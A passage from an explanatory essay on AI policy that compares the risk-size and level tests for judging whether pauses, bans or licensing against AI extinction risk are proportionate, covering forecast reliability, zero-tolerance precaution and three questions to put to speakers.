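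If the risk is about 1% a year, the risk-size test favours almost any pause that reduces it. In the earlier example, the six-month delay from an American ban alone lowered the average yearly risk from 1% to 0.95%. Even that reduction would avoid four million expected deaths a year, far more than enough to justify a cost of $1 trillion.

The delay falls short under the level test, because it still leaves the risk thousands of times above a limit of 1 in a million. Anyone who accepts both the estimate and the limit should be asking for an international agreement. If the danger lies in future systems, as Hubinger's view of current models suggests, a halt need not cover the models already in use.

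A forecast also may not measure the risk that either test requires. Experts who estimate the probability of a catastrophe usually factor in the precautions they expect people to adopt. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI would have a 20% chance of causing extinction without regulation and almost none with it, and gives regulation a 50% chance. The forecast is then about 10%, which is neither the unmitigated risk nor the residual risk under any particular measure. If people take the 10% as a reason to worry less, regulation becomes less likely and the forecast rises.

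### Arguing that the numbers are unreliable

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no past cases to count. Astronomers can derive the probability of some asteroid impacts from an established theory, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, and nobody can check a forecaster's record on events that have never happened.

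This is a serious objection to the risk-size test, which requires multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. People who judge precautions by how plausible a threat is, as Steel does, can still apply a rough version of the test, but they cannot say whether a pause costing $1 trillion is worth the money.

The objection is weaker against the level test, which doesn't need an estimate of the unmitigated risk. But officials still need evidence about the residual risk, and if nobody can estimate the chance of extinction without safeguards, it will be hard to estimate under a licensing scheme too, which pushes officials towards blunter measures.

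When the numbers are unreliable, the two tests therefore tend to support opposite conclusions. An opponent of restrictions can say that no one has shown the danger to be large, and a supporter can say that no one has shown the safeguards to be sufficient. Both may be right, but they disagree about who must produce the missing evidence, a question the Commission wanted authorities to decide case by case.

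Narayanan and Kapoor advised against restricting AI development, but favoured policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. In November 2026, writing with Rishi Bommasani, they called AI transformative and took seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but regarded society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

Their rule fits neither test exactly. In the earlier example of four measures against one disaster, light inspection comes closest to satisfying the rule because it at least breaks even when the disaster is ten times less likely than the first estimate. If the disaster is a hundred times more likely, light inspection still leaves 500 expected deaths a year. A policy can therefore be worthwhile at every estimate but far too weak at the high end, and someone with a strict level of protection would reject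 it for that reason.

### Arguing from zero tolerance

The opposite position is that no risk of extinction is acceptable, so any measure against it is justified. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* comes close to this, arguing that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible adverse effects, including any existential threat. The paper draws on the World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not go ahead until people fully understand their potential harm. It also argues that developers should bear the burden of proof because they hold most of the relevant information.

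The paper concedes that this reading of precaution does not yet have enough international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay. Full understanding is also an odd standard for a product, because people use many medicines safely without fully understanding how they work.

A government that refuses all risk is choosing its level of protection, which world trade rules allow, though the Commission advised against choosing zero risk. But that choice does not justify every measure. A national ban would still fail if foreign developers could build the same system, and a ban on all AI products would be excessive because some of them, such as spam filters, could not plausibly lead to human extinction. Governments already make a similar distinction with nuclear technology, controlling enriched uranium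 tightly but letting hospitals use radioactive materials under licence.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* interprets "cost-effective" precautions as the cheapest way to achieve a given end. On that reading, even someone who accepts no risk of extinction has to compare the measures that would eliminate that risk and choose the least burdensome.

### Three questions for the speaker

Anyone who hears a measure against AI called proportionate or disproportionate can find out what the speaker means by asking three questions.

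- **How much risk may remain once the measure is in force?** Someone using the level test can answer before hearing the price. Someone using the risk-size test will want to know what it would cost to reduce the risk further.
- **Would you still want the measure if it cost ten times as much?** Under the level test the answer is yes, unless a cheaper measure reaches the same level. Under the risk-size test it depends on whether the benefit is still worth the higher cost.
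- **Would you accept a milder measure that protected people equally well?** Both tests lead to yes. A speaker who says no wants the measure for some other reason, such as a dislike of AI companies or a wish to slow the loss of jobs, and should defend it on that ground.
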